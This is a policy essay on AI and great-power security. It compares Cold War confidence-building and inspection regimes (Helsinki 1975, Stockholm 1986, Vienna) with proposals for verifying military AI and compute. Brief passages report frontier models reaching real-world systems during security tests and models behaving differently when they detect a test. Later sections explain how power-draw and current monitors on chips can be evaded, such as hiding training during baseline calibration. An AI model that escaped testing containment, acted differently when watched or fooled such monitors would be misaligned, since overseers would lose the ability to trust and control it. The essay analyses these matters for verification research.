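Chinese and Western officials now describe the cyber danger from AI in similar terms. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could reshape cyber operations within months. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that cybersecurity was entering a phase of "AI versus AI". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. This is a change from 2021, when Horowitz and Scharre saw no clearly shared interest among the great powers in how states behave in cyberspace.

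But Chen presented the danger largely as one that foreign powers pose to China. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find weaknesses quickly and in large numbers, and he said nothing about China's own offensive operations. He also called AI a new arena of rivalry between major powers and urged self-reliance and national mobilisation to develop it, according to Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). A government that sees the American models as a foreign threat will want better models of its own. An American official could reach the same conclusion from the leaked documents that Martin mentions, which appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure.

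Beijing has shown more sign of sharing its rivals' fear when the danger is AI that acts without orders. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published guidance that names "loss of control" as a core risk. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) describes recent examples from the summer, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. If an agent broke into a military network in the same way during a crisis, the victim might well blame a rival government that had nothing to do with it.

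Criminals and small states pose a similar problem, because cheap models that anyone can download give them tools that only major powers once had. Schelling counted wars that a third party might provoke among the dangers both superpowers wanted to avoid. The results of 2026 therefore give each government a reason to build better cyber weapons than its rival, and also a reason to want a quick way to tell that rival it was not behind an attack.

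### A sudden lead in general AI

The last candidate is a capability that a rival might soon gain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across a wide range of important tasks and act with some autonomy. Some strategists fear that the first state to build it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block its missiles. A rival that expected this might attack first, perhaps by bombing or sabotaging the laboratories and data centres involved.

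Better warning would do little to calm this fear. In the 1950s, a government that could see that no bombers were coming could safely wait another day, but a government that expects to fall permanently behind believes its position gets worse every day it waits, even if nobody is preparing to attack.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, includes conflicting views on how real the danger is. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. Such an attack would be enormously complex and impossible to rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect key systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that this may not matter, because leaders act on what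 they believe, and a government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to such a capability may still attack.

They also disagree about whether a fast race makes this more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk is a long period when nobody knows how close the others are, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on rivals being open while they compete, but competing gives them strong reasons to keep secrets.

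AI Frontiers finds that leaders already treat AI as a contest in which second place is worthless, although they did not treat earlier weapons this way. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 and still considered itself in the race. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model than Americans expected, commentators immediately called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

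Leads in AI have not looked permanent so far. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models anyone could download were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber tests, and its later evaluation found smaller gaps. But it warned that downloadable models might not match the most recent advances as quickly.

Washington and Beijing share this fear in one sense, since each fears the other's lead in AI, but each would welcome a lead of its own. The Trump administration states in its national security strategy that AI "will decide the future", and China promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve leadership in its latest five-year plan. In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Schelling's bargain worked for governments that preferred peace to a successful first strike, but it is much less useful to a government that would rather be ahead than level, even if it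 has no plans to attack.

### The case against a common threat

These dangers are separate threats, and no single agreement could address them all. A limit on tracking submarines would not prevent cyberattacks, and a promise to keep humans in charge of launch would not slow conventional war. The dangers also affect different countries. Tracking worries states with few or exposed nuclear weapons, while a cyberattack on power or banking could hurt a rich country with a large arsenal as badly as a poor one.

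Governments also rank the dangers differently. Chen's article lists six major risks from AI, and the first is to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", by which he means rumours and hostile material that AI can produce cheaply. His list includes military operations, but also American technology controls. Washington regards those controls as protection, so both governments could say they want to reduce the risks of AI and mean conflicting policies.

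Biden and Xi's agreement on human control of nuclear weapons is weaker evidence of shared fear than it may seem, because neither government had to give up an advantage it wanted. AI Frontiers argues that the agreement was easy to reach because neither leader would ever have considered letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise could still be useful, since a later leader under more pressure might think differently.

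A state that expects to lead in military AI has particular reason to be wary of CBMs. Horowitz thinks the United States may be cautious about them because sharing information could help China make its systems more reliable, and therefore more effective. China, which hopes to catch up or move ahead, could hesitate to share its own secrets for the same reason.

AI has also not produced a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The escaped test models and the Zero Energy results alarmed officials, but they did not leave two leaders wondering whether they could still stop a war. Rivals can agree on confidence-building measures without such a scare, as they did at Helsinki in 1975. But the governments that signed that agreement had watched each other's armies for decades and already had a fairly clear idea of what an invasion would look like.

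## How inspection made military notices believable

The Helsinki Final Act, signed on 1 August 1975, did little to help governments tell an exercise from an invasion. Each signatory promised 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops. This promise was politically but not legally binding, and on Soviet territory it covered only land within 250 kilometres of the European border. Hosts could choose whether to invite observers, and no state had a right to inspect.

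According to the U.S. State Department's *CSCE/CBM's* (1977), a secret background paper since declassified, Soviet negotiators answered a proposal for 60 days' notice by suggesting five. Their military advisers suspected that the West wanted early notice to get its intelligence-gathering into place, and they had similar suspicions about observers.

The first Soviet notice complied with the rules. On Sunday 4 January 1976 the defence ministry called in foreign attachés and gave them exactly the required 21 days' warning of Kavkaz, an exercise in the Caucasus with "about 25,000 troops". Moscow invited observers from five nearby countries, treated them courteously and showed them little of military interest. American analysts thought that Kavkaz might have involved well below 25,000 troops, and that Moscow might have announced it mainly to improve its record. Overstating the number would have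 done no harm in this case, but foreign governments also had no agreed way to check whether a notice understated it.

### How a notice could mislead

Richard Darilek recalls in *East–West Confidence-Building* that critics soon raised a more serious objection. A government planning a surprise attack could announce an exercise, and even invite observers, as a cover. It could then move tanks, fuel and ammunition towards the border in plain view, and the neighbour, taking this for the exercise, would leave its own forces in barracks. In the model of surprise attack, the notice would lower p, the neighbour's estimate of the chance of attack, just when p ought to rise. According to Darilek, the first generation of CBMs could not solve this problem of false confidence.

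Events around Poland in 1981 exposed a related weakness. Solidarity, an independent trade union movement, was challenging the Polish communist government, and the Soviet Union held large exercises in and near Poland to intimidate the reformers. SIPRI's history of the European measures describes two of them. In the spring, four Warsaw Pact armies took part in Soyuz-81 inside Poland. The Pact gave no notice, saying the exercise involved fewer than 25,000 troops. In the autumn, Moscow announced an exercise but left out its name and the number of troops, which was apparently about 100,000. It described the area so loosely that the exercise could have been anywhere in a zone about as large as Poland.

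The purpose was to frighten, so nobody was lulled into a false sense of security. But the other signatories had no right to count the troops in Soyuz-81, and they could do little about the autumn notice except complain. Kosaka (2026) argues in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process* that advance notice should make such shows of force harder, because a government has to wait three weeks before staging one. That may be true of a government that follows the rule, but in 1981 Moscow decided for itself when the rule applied. A three-week delay also does little to weaken a threat that lasts for months.

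Compliance was sometimes better. Between 1975 and 1986, states gave notice of 72 large manoeuvres and admitted observers to 47 of them, although under narrow restrictions. These totals come from an article for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the CSCE, by Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel who advised Germany's mission to the organization.

### What changed at Stockholm

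The Stockholm negotiators lowered the thresholds and made the main promises compulsory.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for amphibious landings or parachute drops |
| Observers | If the host chooses | Compulsory invitation at 17,000 troops; 5,000 for landings or drops |
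| Calendar of exercises | None | Every 15 November, for the following year |
| Largest exercises | No restriction | Above 40,000 troops, only if in the calendar; above 75,000, only if announced a year earlier still |
| Inspection | None | On demand, up to three a year in each country |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of the European border | Everything west of the Urals |

Governments had to give notice of the largest exercises by a fixed date, so the minimum notice was shorter than the one and two years that writers usually cite. A government could list an exercise of 50,000 troops on 15 November and begin it on 1 January, about seven weeks later. For an exercise of 80,000 troops, the minimum was a little over 13 months. Even so, a government that suddenly wanted to mass 80,000 troops beside a neighbour could no longer call the operation a routine exercise without breaking the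 agreement.

Observers went where the host took them, with a daily briefing, a map and binoculars that the host had approved. They could confirm that an announced exercise matched its description, but they could not uncover an unannounced one. Inspectors, by contrast, could go to an area their own government chose because it suspected a large exercise there, whether or not the exercise had been announced.

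Under the CSCE document, a government requesting an inspection had to give its reasons, but the other side could not delay the visit by disputing them. The country to be inspected had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to look around from the ground, the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. Afterwards their government sent a report to all 35 states. These reports mattered to small and neutral countries, which had no spy satellites and would otherwise have had to rely on what a superpower told them.

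Under these rules, a Western government that doubted the Soviet account of Soyuz-81 could have sent a team to inspect the exercise. Poland could not have done so, because members of the same alliance had no right to inspect each other (SIPRI, 1988). Although the exercises threatened Poland most, it would have had to rely on Western governments to inspect them.

### Why Moscow let the inspectors in

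For decades the Soviet Union had treated on-site inspection as espionage. At Stockholm, its delegation spent much of the first two years arguing for a general promise not to use force, while NATO pressed for measures it could check. On 19 August 1986, a month before the deadline, the chief Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, publicly accepted inspection (*Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*, Los Angeles Times).

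Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the change to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the diplomat negotiating in Stockholm. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience when he took office in 1985, and he gave his negotiators more freedom than his predecessor did. The three overcame opposition from the military and the KGB, the Soviet security service. Hotta finds that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which embarrassed Moscow over its secrecy, was not decisive.

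The Soviet position had also been softening for some time. In separate talks on troop cuts in Central Europe, Moscow had accepted some form of inspection by June 1983, before Gorbachev came to power. Its draft treaty of February 1986 allowed inspections, but only in response to "justifiable requests", according to the SIPRI yearbook. That condition would have let the host reject any request it called unjustified, and Moscow's main concession at Stockholm was to give up the right to decide whether a request was justified.

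In return, NATO accepted higher thresholds for notice and observers in the last days of bargaining than it had wanted, and it failed to get a yearly exchange of data on military units and budgets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986). The final document also contained a long declaration against the use of force. The terms limited how much an inspection could help an enemy. Hosts could keep inspectors out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft, so inspectors could count tanks in a field without learning how thick the armour was.

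Shared danger alone does not explain why Moscow accepted verification, because the danger of war in Europe had existed throughout the years when it refused. Moscow agreed after different Soviet officials gained the final say over secrecy, although the limits on inspection probably made it easier for them to win the argument.

### The attacker's dilemma

Inspection was the main answer to the problem of false confidence. Darilek argues that a government planning a surprise attack would have two bad choices. It could keep complying, which meant announcing its troop movements and admitting foreigners who might notice that units were carrying live ammunition or that field hospitals were opening. Trying to hide these signs would also slow its preparations. Or it could refuse to let inspectors in, which would itself warn the victim. He later uses "double bind" for a stricter set of measures that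 NATO proposed in 1989, but the same logic applies to Stockholm.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong the warning could be. Suppose that a government sees unexplained troop movements across the border and puts the chance that they are preparations for an attack at 5 percent. Suppose also that an attacker would refuse an inspection 90 percent of the time, and an innocent state 5 percent of the time, perhaps because of a bureaucratic muddle or an unrelated secret. These numbers are invented. If the neighbour refuses, the chance of an attack becomes

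(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.045 / 0.0925, or about 49 percent.

In 2,000 such situations, 100 states would be attackers and 1,900 would be innocent. Ninety of the attackers and 95 of the innocent states would refuse inspection, so attackers would account for 90 of the 185 refusals. Of the 1,815 states that agreed, only 10 would be attackers. Agreement would therefore lower the estimated chance of an attack from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, even before the inspectors arrived.

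The Stockholm rule made a refusal much more informative by obliging states to accept inspection, so that refusing was abnormal. If inspection were voluntary, many innocent governments would refuse out of habit, as the Soviet Union had done for years. If 60 percent of them did, there would be 1,140 innocent refusals alongside the 90 guilty ones, and a refusal would raise the estimated chance of an attack only from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

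A clever attacker would see this and let the inspectors in. If every attacker did so, agreeing to an inspection would reveal nothing, and only the inspectors' findings would be informative. Suppose they recognised half of all attack preparations and never raised a false alarm. After an inspection that found nothing, the chance of an attack would still be about 2.6 percent, roughly half of what it had been. Inspection therefore reduces false confidence but does not eliminate it, and a government that treats a clean report as proof of peaceful intent makes the mistake that the critics of Helsinki feared.

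Innocent governments had a selfish reason to accept inspections, because a refusal could also be dangerous for them. In the earlier model of surprise attack, a peaceful government would strike first once it put the chance of being attacked above 40 percent, or above 63 percent if it had better warning. A refusal that raised its estimate to 49 percent would cause a war in the first case but not in the second. In Europe, a worried government could take the milder step of calling up its reserves, but its neighbour might then have felt threatened too.

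### Ways around the rules

An attacker had several ways to escape the dilemma. The most obvious was to use alerts, surprise exercises exempt from advance notice. Governments had to invite observers only if an alert lasted more than 72 hours, which was long enough for an army to do a lot without invited observers present.

Experts disagree about how large an alert could be. Richter reads the limits on exercises above 40,000 and 75,000 troops as a ban on big unannounced ones. Darilek thinks a government could still stage large alerts "with impunity" in a crisis, and so repeat what Moscow had done to Poland. The wording supports Darilek's reading, because the limits apply to activities "subject to prior notification" and another paragraph exempts alerts from that requirement.

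The quota was another weakness. No country had to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. A country that had already accepted three could refuse a fourth without breaking any rule, so its refusal would be much weaker evidence that it was preparing an attack. A government with nothing to hide could waive the limit, and Darilek observes that doing so in a crisis would build confidence. But an inspecting government also had to decide whether to save its one inspection of a country that year for a worse emergency.

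Some critics believed that an attacker could prepare within the rules, undergo several inspections and still achieve surprise. Others thought no sensible general would accept the risk of chance discovery. Smaller exercises were another loophole, because the notice rule covered only troops taking part in a single activity under one command. NATO wanted later agreements to cover more of the Warsaw Pact's smaller exercises. The rule did not require notice of ships and aircraft operating independently of a land exercise, which suited NATO, the stronger side at sea.

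Even without these gaps, the Bayesian argument assumes that leaders in a crisis revise their opinions when they receive new evidence. *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis* (Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues, 1987) examined this assumption through two political-military games, run at RAND, an American research institute, in the spring of 1986, before the Stockholm talks had ended. Players took the roles of governments in an invented crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union, with possible European CSBMs in force. The aim was to learn whether the measures would help players make crucial distinctions, make no difference, or do more harm than good.

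The games produced no evidence that the measures could reduce miscalculation or misunderstanding, but the measures did not appear to make misunderstandings worse either. The players tended to concentrate on what they already believed and ignore evidence about the other side's intentions. In the example above, such players would not change their estimate of the chance of an attack after hearing that the neighbour had refused an inspection.

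Two games are very little evidence, and the players had neither the staff nor the fears of a real government. The result is still awkward for supporters of CBMs, and harder to dismiss because Darilek was one of the eight authors. It suggests that the measures may help most before a crisis. Officers who have read dozens of notices and watched exercises year after year know what is normal, and can warn their leaders early when something is wrong. An inspection report may not change leaders' minds once they have decided.

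### The first inspections

The Stockholm rules took effect on 1 January 1987. According to the SIPRI yearbook, Western observers saw room for improvement at an exercise in Czechoslovakia that February, but reported meticulous compliance in East Germany in March and April. Eastern observers complained that Western governments had announced some April exercises late. In August an American team inspected Soviet forces near Minsk, and in September a British team inspected a joint Soviet and East German exercise.

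There had been at least nine inspections by 26 April 1988, according to figures a British defence minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1988).

| Inspecting state | Exercises inspected |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 3 NATO |
| United States | 3 Warsaw Pact |
| United Kingdom | 2 Warsaw Pact |
| East Germany | 1 NATO |

The minister said that no evidence of non-compliance had emerged. In October 1989 a colleague was still reporting that Warsaw Pact exercises complied with the rules (Hansard, 1989). Inspections were also cheap, and Britain spent about £12,000 on its own in 1987 and £39,300 in 1988, according to another answer in Hansard (1989). SIPRI (1989) judged that states had observed the rules, including those on short-notice inspection, much better than one might have expected.

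This record is far better than that of the Helsinki measures, and it shows that rival armies could admit each other's officers on 36 hours' notice without losing vital secrets. It is weaker evidence that inspection would expose an attacker, because there is no sign that anyone planned an attack. The 1988 yearbook called the Stockholm rules "fair weather" measures, which put tolerable limits on armies that did not intend aggression. Gorbachev was also trying to improve relations with the West in these years, so his government might have sent honest notices even if nobody could check them.

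Satellites also helped. The same yearbook described recent advances in satellite observation as more important than the Stockholm measures, and said that together they had made secret preparations for an attack virtually impossible. It added that this gave armies a stronger reason to invest in deception. Darilek accepts that neighbours would mostly have learned about the exercises anyway. He sees more value in the habit of telling them and in being able to ask a rival a question and expect an answer.

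Inspection also spread to agreements with much more at stake. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a whole class of their missiles and provided for several hundred inspections on Soviet territory over 13 years. Kosaka argues that Stockholm paved the way for this treaty and for later ones on long-range nuclear missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. The order of events is consistent with this argument, but the same Soviet leaders wanted both agreements and might have accepted inspection of missiles without trying it on troops first.

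### The Vienna Documents of 1990 and 1992

Negotiators meeting in Vienna from March 1989 filled several of the gaps. In the Vienna Document of 1990, states agreed to exchange information every year on their forces and military budgets, which NATO had failed to obtain at Stockholm, and to let foreign officers visit units to check it. States could now inspect members of their own alliance, as the Soviet Union's allies had requested. They also set up a computer network for sending notices and a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna.

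The 1990 document partly addressed the problem of alerts. Any state could ask another to explain an "unusual" military activity, whatever its size, and the other had to respond. Such a rule would have been of some use to Poland in 1981. But it applied only after troops had begun to move, and alerts remained exempt from advance notice.

Limits on the exercises themselves took longer. According to SIPRI's history, negotiators could not agree in 1990 on anything stricter than the Stockholm terms. The Vienna Document of March 1992 set stricter limits, allowing each state only one exercise with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any two years, and no more than six a year with more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It also lowered the threshold for advance notice to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and the threshold for inviting observers to 13,000 troops.

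NATO had wanted even tougher limits. During the parallel talks on conventional forces, it proposed that states keep some of their tanks and artillery in monitored storage and give 42 days' notice before calling up 40,000 or more reservists. An attacker would have had to break these rules early and visibly. Negotiators left these rules out of the treaty of November 1990, partly because time ran out and partly because the Soviet threat was fading. Darilek concludes that governments may find it easier to give up weapons than to accept restrictions on how they use the ones they keep. States adopted the 1992 limits only after the Soviet Union had broken up and few Europeans still feared the massed tank attack that the rules could best detect.

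## Checking military AI without disclosing its algorithms

Inspectors who visited Soviet exercises under the Stockholm rules could count tanks in a field, and the tanks could not easily be turned into something else after the inspectors left. A drone's software isn't visible from the outside, and engineers could replace it the same evening with a forbidden version that fires without human approval, then copy that version to a thousand other drones. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that updating software is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant, so an inspection that finds no violations soon goes out of date.

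Opening the software to inspectors could give a rival a copy of the system's weights. These are the millions or billions of numbers that a machine-learning system acquires in training, and its behaviour depends on them. With a copy, the rival could measure how well the system recognises a camouflaged missile launcher and search for a paint pattern that makes it miss one. It could also use the copy in its own weapons. Even a state that is complying therefore has reason to refuse the access that would best prove its compliance.

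### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms. In their model, one state might arm and another wants to stop it. Monitoring has to make detection likely enough that the first state prefers to comply, without revealing so much that the second state would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring does both, the two states cannot make a deal that would have left both better off.

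An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the inspected state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 15 if it is caught. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 40 percent, the point where the expected gain (0.6 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 15). Suppose also that every 10 percentage points of detection require access worth 2 to the inspecting state in a war, and that the inspecting state will break the deal if its advantage exceeds 6. The inspected state can then safely allow only a 30 percent chance of detection, which is too low to deter cheating. If a new method halves the value of what leaks, the inspected state can allow up to 60 percent, so any arrangement above 40 percent and up to 60 percent will work. Most technical proposals for checking AI are meant to reduce the leak in this way.

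Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three different settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

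Politics also affects how much checking is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a seismologist. Coe and Vaynman answer such arguments by saying that domestic opponents of arms control are powerful only because the trade-off rules out inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. That may be true in general, but a gap of four inspections a year is hard to explain by secrecy alone.

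The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has few other uses. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which may also see valuable commercial processes. Nuclear power falls in between. A plant that enriches fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little about the country's tanks or submarines.

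The AI software that helps a delivery drone avoid a power line may help a military drone do the same, so an inspector has to look closely to tell civilian from military software. Armies may also use related software for intelligence, logistics and targeting, so a close look at one system could expose many others. These problems favour rules about what a machine does over rules about what software a state may own, although a rival can observe a violation of rules about behaviour only after it has happened.

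### Watching what the machine does

The least intrusive method is to watch how the weapon behaves without inspecting its software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous naval vessels should behave near other ships, and perhaps for how armed ones should signal before using force. A rival's sailors would see the vessel's course, speed and signals, while its sensors, code and training data would stay secret. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked similarly, since it regulated manoeuvres without requiring anyone to know what a captain was thinking.

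Such observations prove only that a vessel obeyed the rules while someone was watching. A vessel that broke a rule in 3 percent of encounters would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 encounters without a violation. A clean peacetime record is also weak evidence of how a vessel would behave in a crisis, when its software may receive signals it has never processed before. And a state that wanted to cheat could have its vessels follow the rules for years, then update their software just before an attack.

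Outside observers cannot verify compliance with Biden and Xi's agreement on human control over nuclear weapons because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, an adversary probably could not see how a state uses AI in nuclear command and control.

States can also regulate physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as a weapon's size, range or payload. If governments feared swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, including those steered by people. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. A cheat would have to hide the drones, which is much harder than hiding software. But armies would also have to give up human-controlled drones that nobody objected to, and armies that rely on small drones are unlikely to agree.

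### Sharing tests but not results

A government could publish how it tests its autonomous weapons without publishing the results. For example, it could disclose that a drone must complete 5,000 simulated flights with jammed communications before it enters service, and that an officer outside the programme has to sign the results. It could still keep secret any weaknesses the tests found, such as failures in heavy rain. Other armed forces might also learn from the procedures to test more carefully.

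Publishing a testing procedure proves very little about any particular weapon. A state could publish a sound procedure and not follow it, or run the tests and field a weapon that failed them. But a false statement would do limited harm, since no sensible rival would lower its defences because of a published procedure. Like a hotline, the measure can therefore be worth having without verification. It may also give officers from both sides something specific to discuss, such as what a weapon should do when it loses contact with its operator.

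Joint red teaming goes further. A red team attacks a system to find its faults before an enemy does. Two states could form a red team together, or each could let the other's team question one of its systems through a controlled connection that shows the system's answers but not its weights.

Commercial rivals have already tried something close to this. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They checked for invented facts and behaviour the developers had not intended, among other things. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* lists two Claude models and four OpenAI models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, while GPT-4o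 and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated attempts at misuse.

The exchange shows that competitors can test each other's systems without handing over the weights. It is a much weaker precedent for armed forces, because these models were already publicly available and a fault in them gave an enemy no military advantage. A military red team that found a way to confuse a rival's missile-defence software would have found a weakness its own air force could exploit. The host could also present a more cautious system than the one it deploys. Even if the host is honest, some models behave differently when they detect a test, so good results may not predict what a model will do in use.

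### Spot checks on deployed weapons

Inspectors could examine autonomous platforms chosen at random. Suppose that 10 percent of the platforms in a large fleet run forbidden software and that inspectors check 20 of them. The chance that all 20 are compliant is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the inspectors have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one violation. In a fleet of 100 with 10 violators, the chance is slightly higher, at 90 percent, because the inspectors never check the same platform twice.

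A small number of checks can thus deter widespread cheating without exposing the whole fleet, but they are much less effective against a few special weapons. If only 1 percent of the platforms break the rule, 20 checks have an 18 percent chance of finding one. If each check of a compliant platform has a 1 percent chance of wrongly finding a violation, a fully compliant state also has an 18 percent chance of facing at least one false accusation over 20 checks.

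The calculation assumes that the software inspectors sample is the software the platforms use. If crews replace the forbidden version on half the violating platforms before inspectors reach them, the share of platforms on which inspectors could find it falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, and the chance of detection falls from 88 percent to 64 percent. If crews can always replace it in time, the chance is zero, however many platforms the inspectors choose.

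Lamberth and Scharre consider two ways to prevent this. A device on each weapon could monitor the software continuously and report any change. But armies have innocent reasons to improve their software before a war, and alarms from hundreds of weapons at once could persuade a rival that an attack was coming. Alternatively, engineers could build the approved code into hardware that nobody can rewrite. That would prevent secret updates but also keep the owner from quickly fixing a dangerous fault.

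Even if inspectors receive an honest copy of the software and can confirm which model is on board, they may not know what it will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, concludes that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Researchers cannot predict a large model's choices from its weights the way an engineer can calculate a missile's range from its fuel and mass.

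The paper suggests that governments first agree on which parts of a military system inspectors may examine, such as weights, code, training data or logs. It also proposes studying whether the computing power behind a military system predicts how dangerous it is. If it does, inspectors could check that physical quantity without examining the algorithm. This is still a hypothesis, and there is reason to doubt it for small weapons, since a weapon whose model needs little computing power can still fire at the wrong target.

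### Monitoring chips and data centres

Training the most advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. This makes data centres more promising to inspect than software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how states might verify where chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether the results of model evaluations are authentic.

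Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work. They propose six largely independent sources of evidence. The three technical sources are security features inside the chips, external devices that would intercept data passing between chips, and external devices that would measure physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each source could in principle expose a violation that the rest missed, but Baker and colleagues warn that operators will probably be able to get around the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

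Power meters show how hard those problems are. A meter is attractive because the inspector can attach it without trusting the operator's chips or seeing the code. But it measures energy, and the energy a calculation needs depends on the number format, the data and the voltage. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and each unit can legitimately take between 1 and 1.5 joules. The inspector has to accept any reading up to 150 joules. An operator who does the declared work with 100 joules can use the other 50 for hidden work, enough for 100 units at half a joule each.

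Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out this limit in general and measured it on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. With a schedule designed to cheat, they hid at least 41 percent. The limit fell to 5.9 percent when the inspector had the most help, including permission to rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions. Power readings are therefore much more useful as part of an inspection than alone, but the extra access brings back some of the risk to secrets.

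The same signal can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work (sitting idle or running a finished model). A program then flagged any current that differed from this pattern. It detected all 188 episodes in which the operator alternated hidden training with permitted work. It usually did so within about three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

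These results are impressive, but they come from one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If every chip in a data centre with 10,000 chips produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They would need a way to combine or filter the alarms without missing real violations.

The best time to cheat would be while the inspector was recording what normal work looks like. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level was enough to hide one form of concealed training completely. The monitor still raised no alarm on permitted work and recognised openly labelled training more than 99 percent of the time, so an inspector who ran only those two tests would have concluded that it worked.

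Better monitoring can also make spying easier. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival uncertain. Critics in the rival state then demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this loop because it can find more in the same data. For example, a series of brief reports that a data centre complied with the rules could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. Daley wants monitoring systems to let the inspected state check exactly what information leaves the building, but he calls it conjecture whether any system could do this against a hostile government.

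Rules based on computing power also go out of date. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing power needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, reaching the same level three years later would take a sixteenth as much, which might fall below a fixed limit that once covered it. Using a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one, so a state that has already trained or stolen a model can run it outside any monitored data centre.

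Data-centre monitoring is better suited to easing the fear of a sudden lead in general AI than the fear of an accident with an autonomous weapon. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A drone's targeting software could need far less, and a rival could not learn which version the drone was carrying by monitoring a large data centre.

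### Sealing the software until something goes wrong

Explaining some incidents might matter more than inspecting the software in peacetime. If an autonomous boat fires on a foreign patrol, its owner may say that the software malfunctioned, and the other government has to decide whether to believe it. A cryptographic commitment made beforehand could help by making later changes to the evidence detectable.

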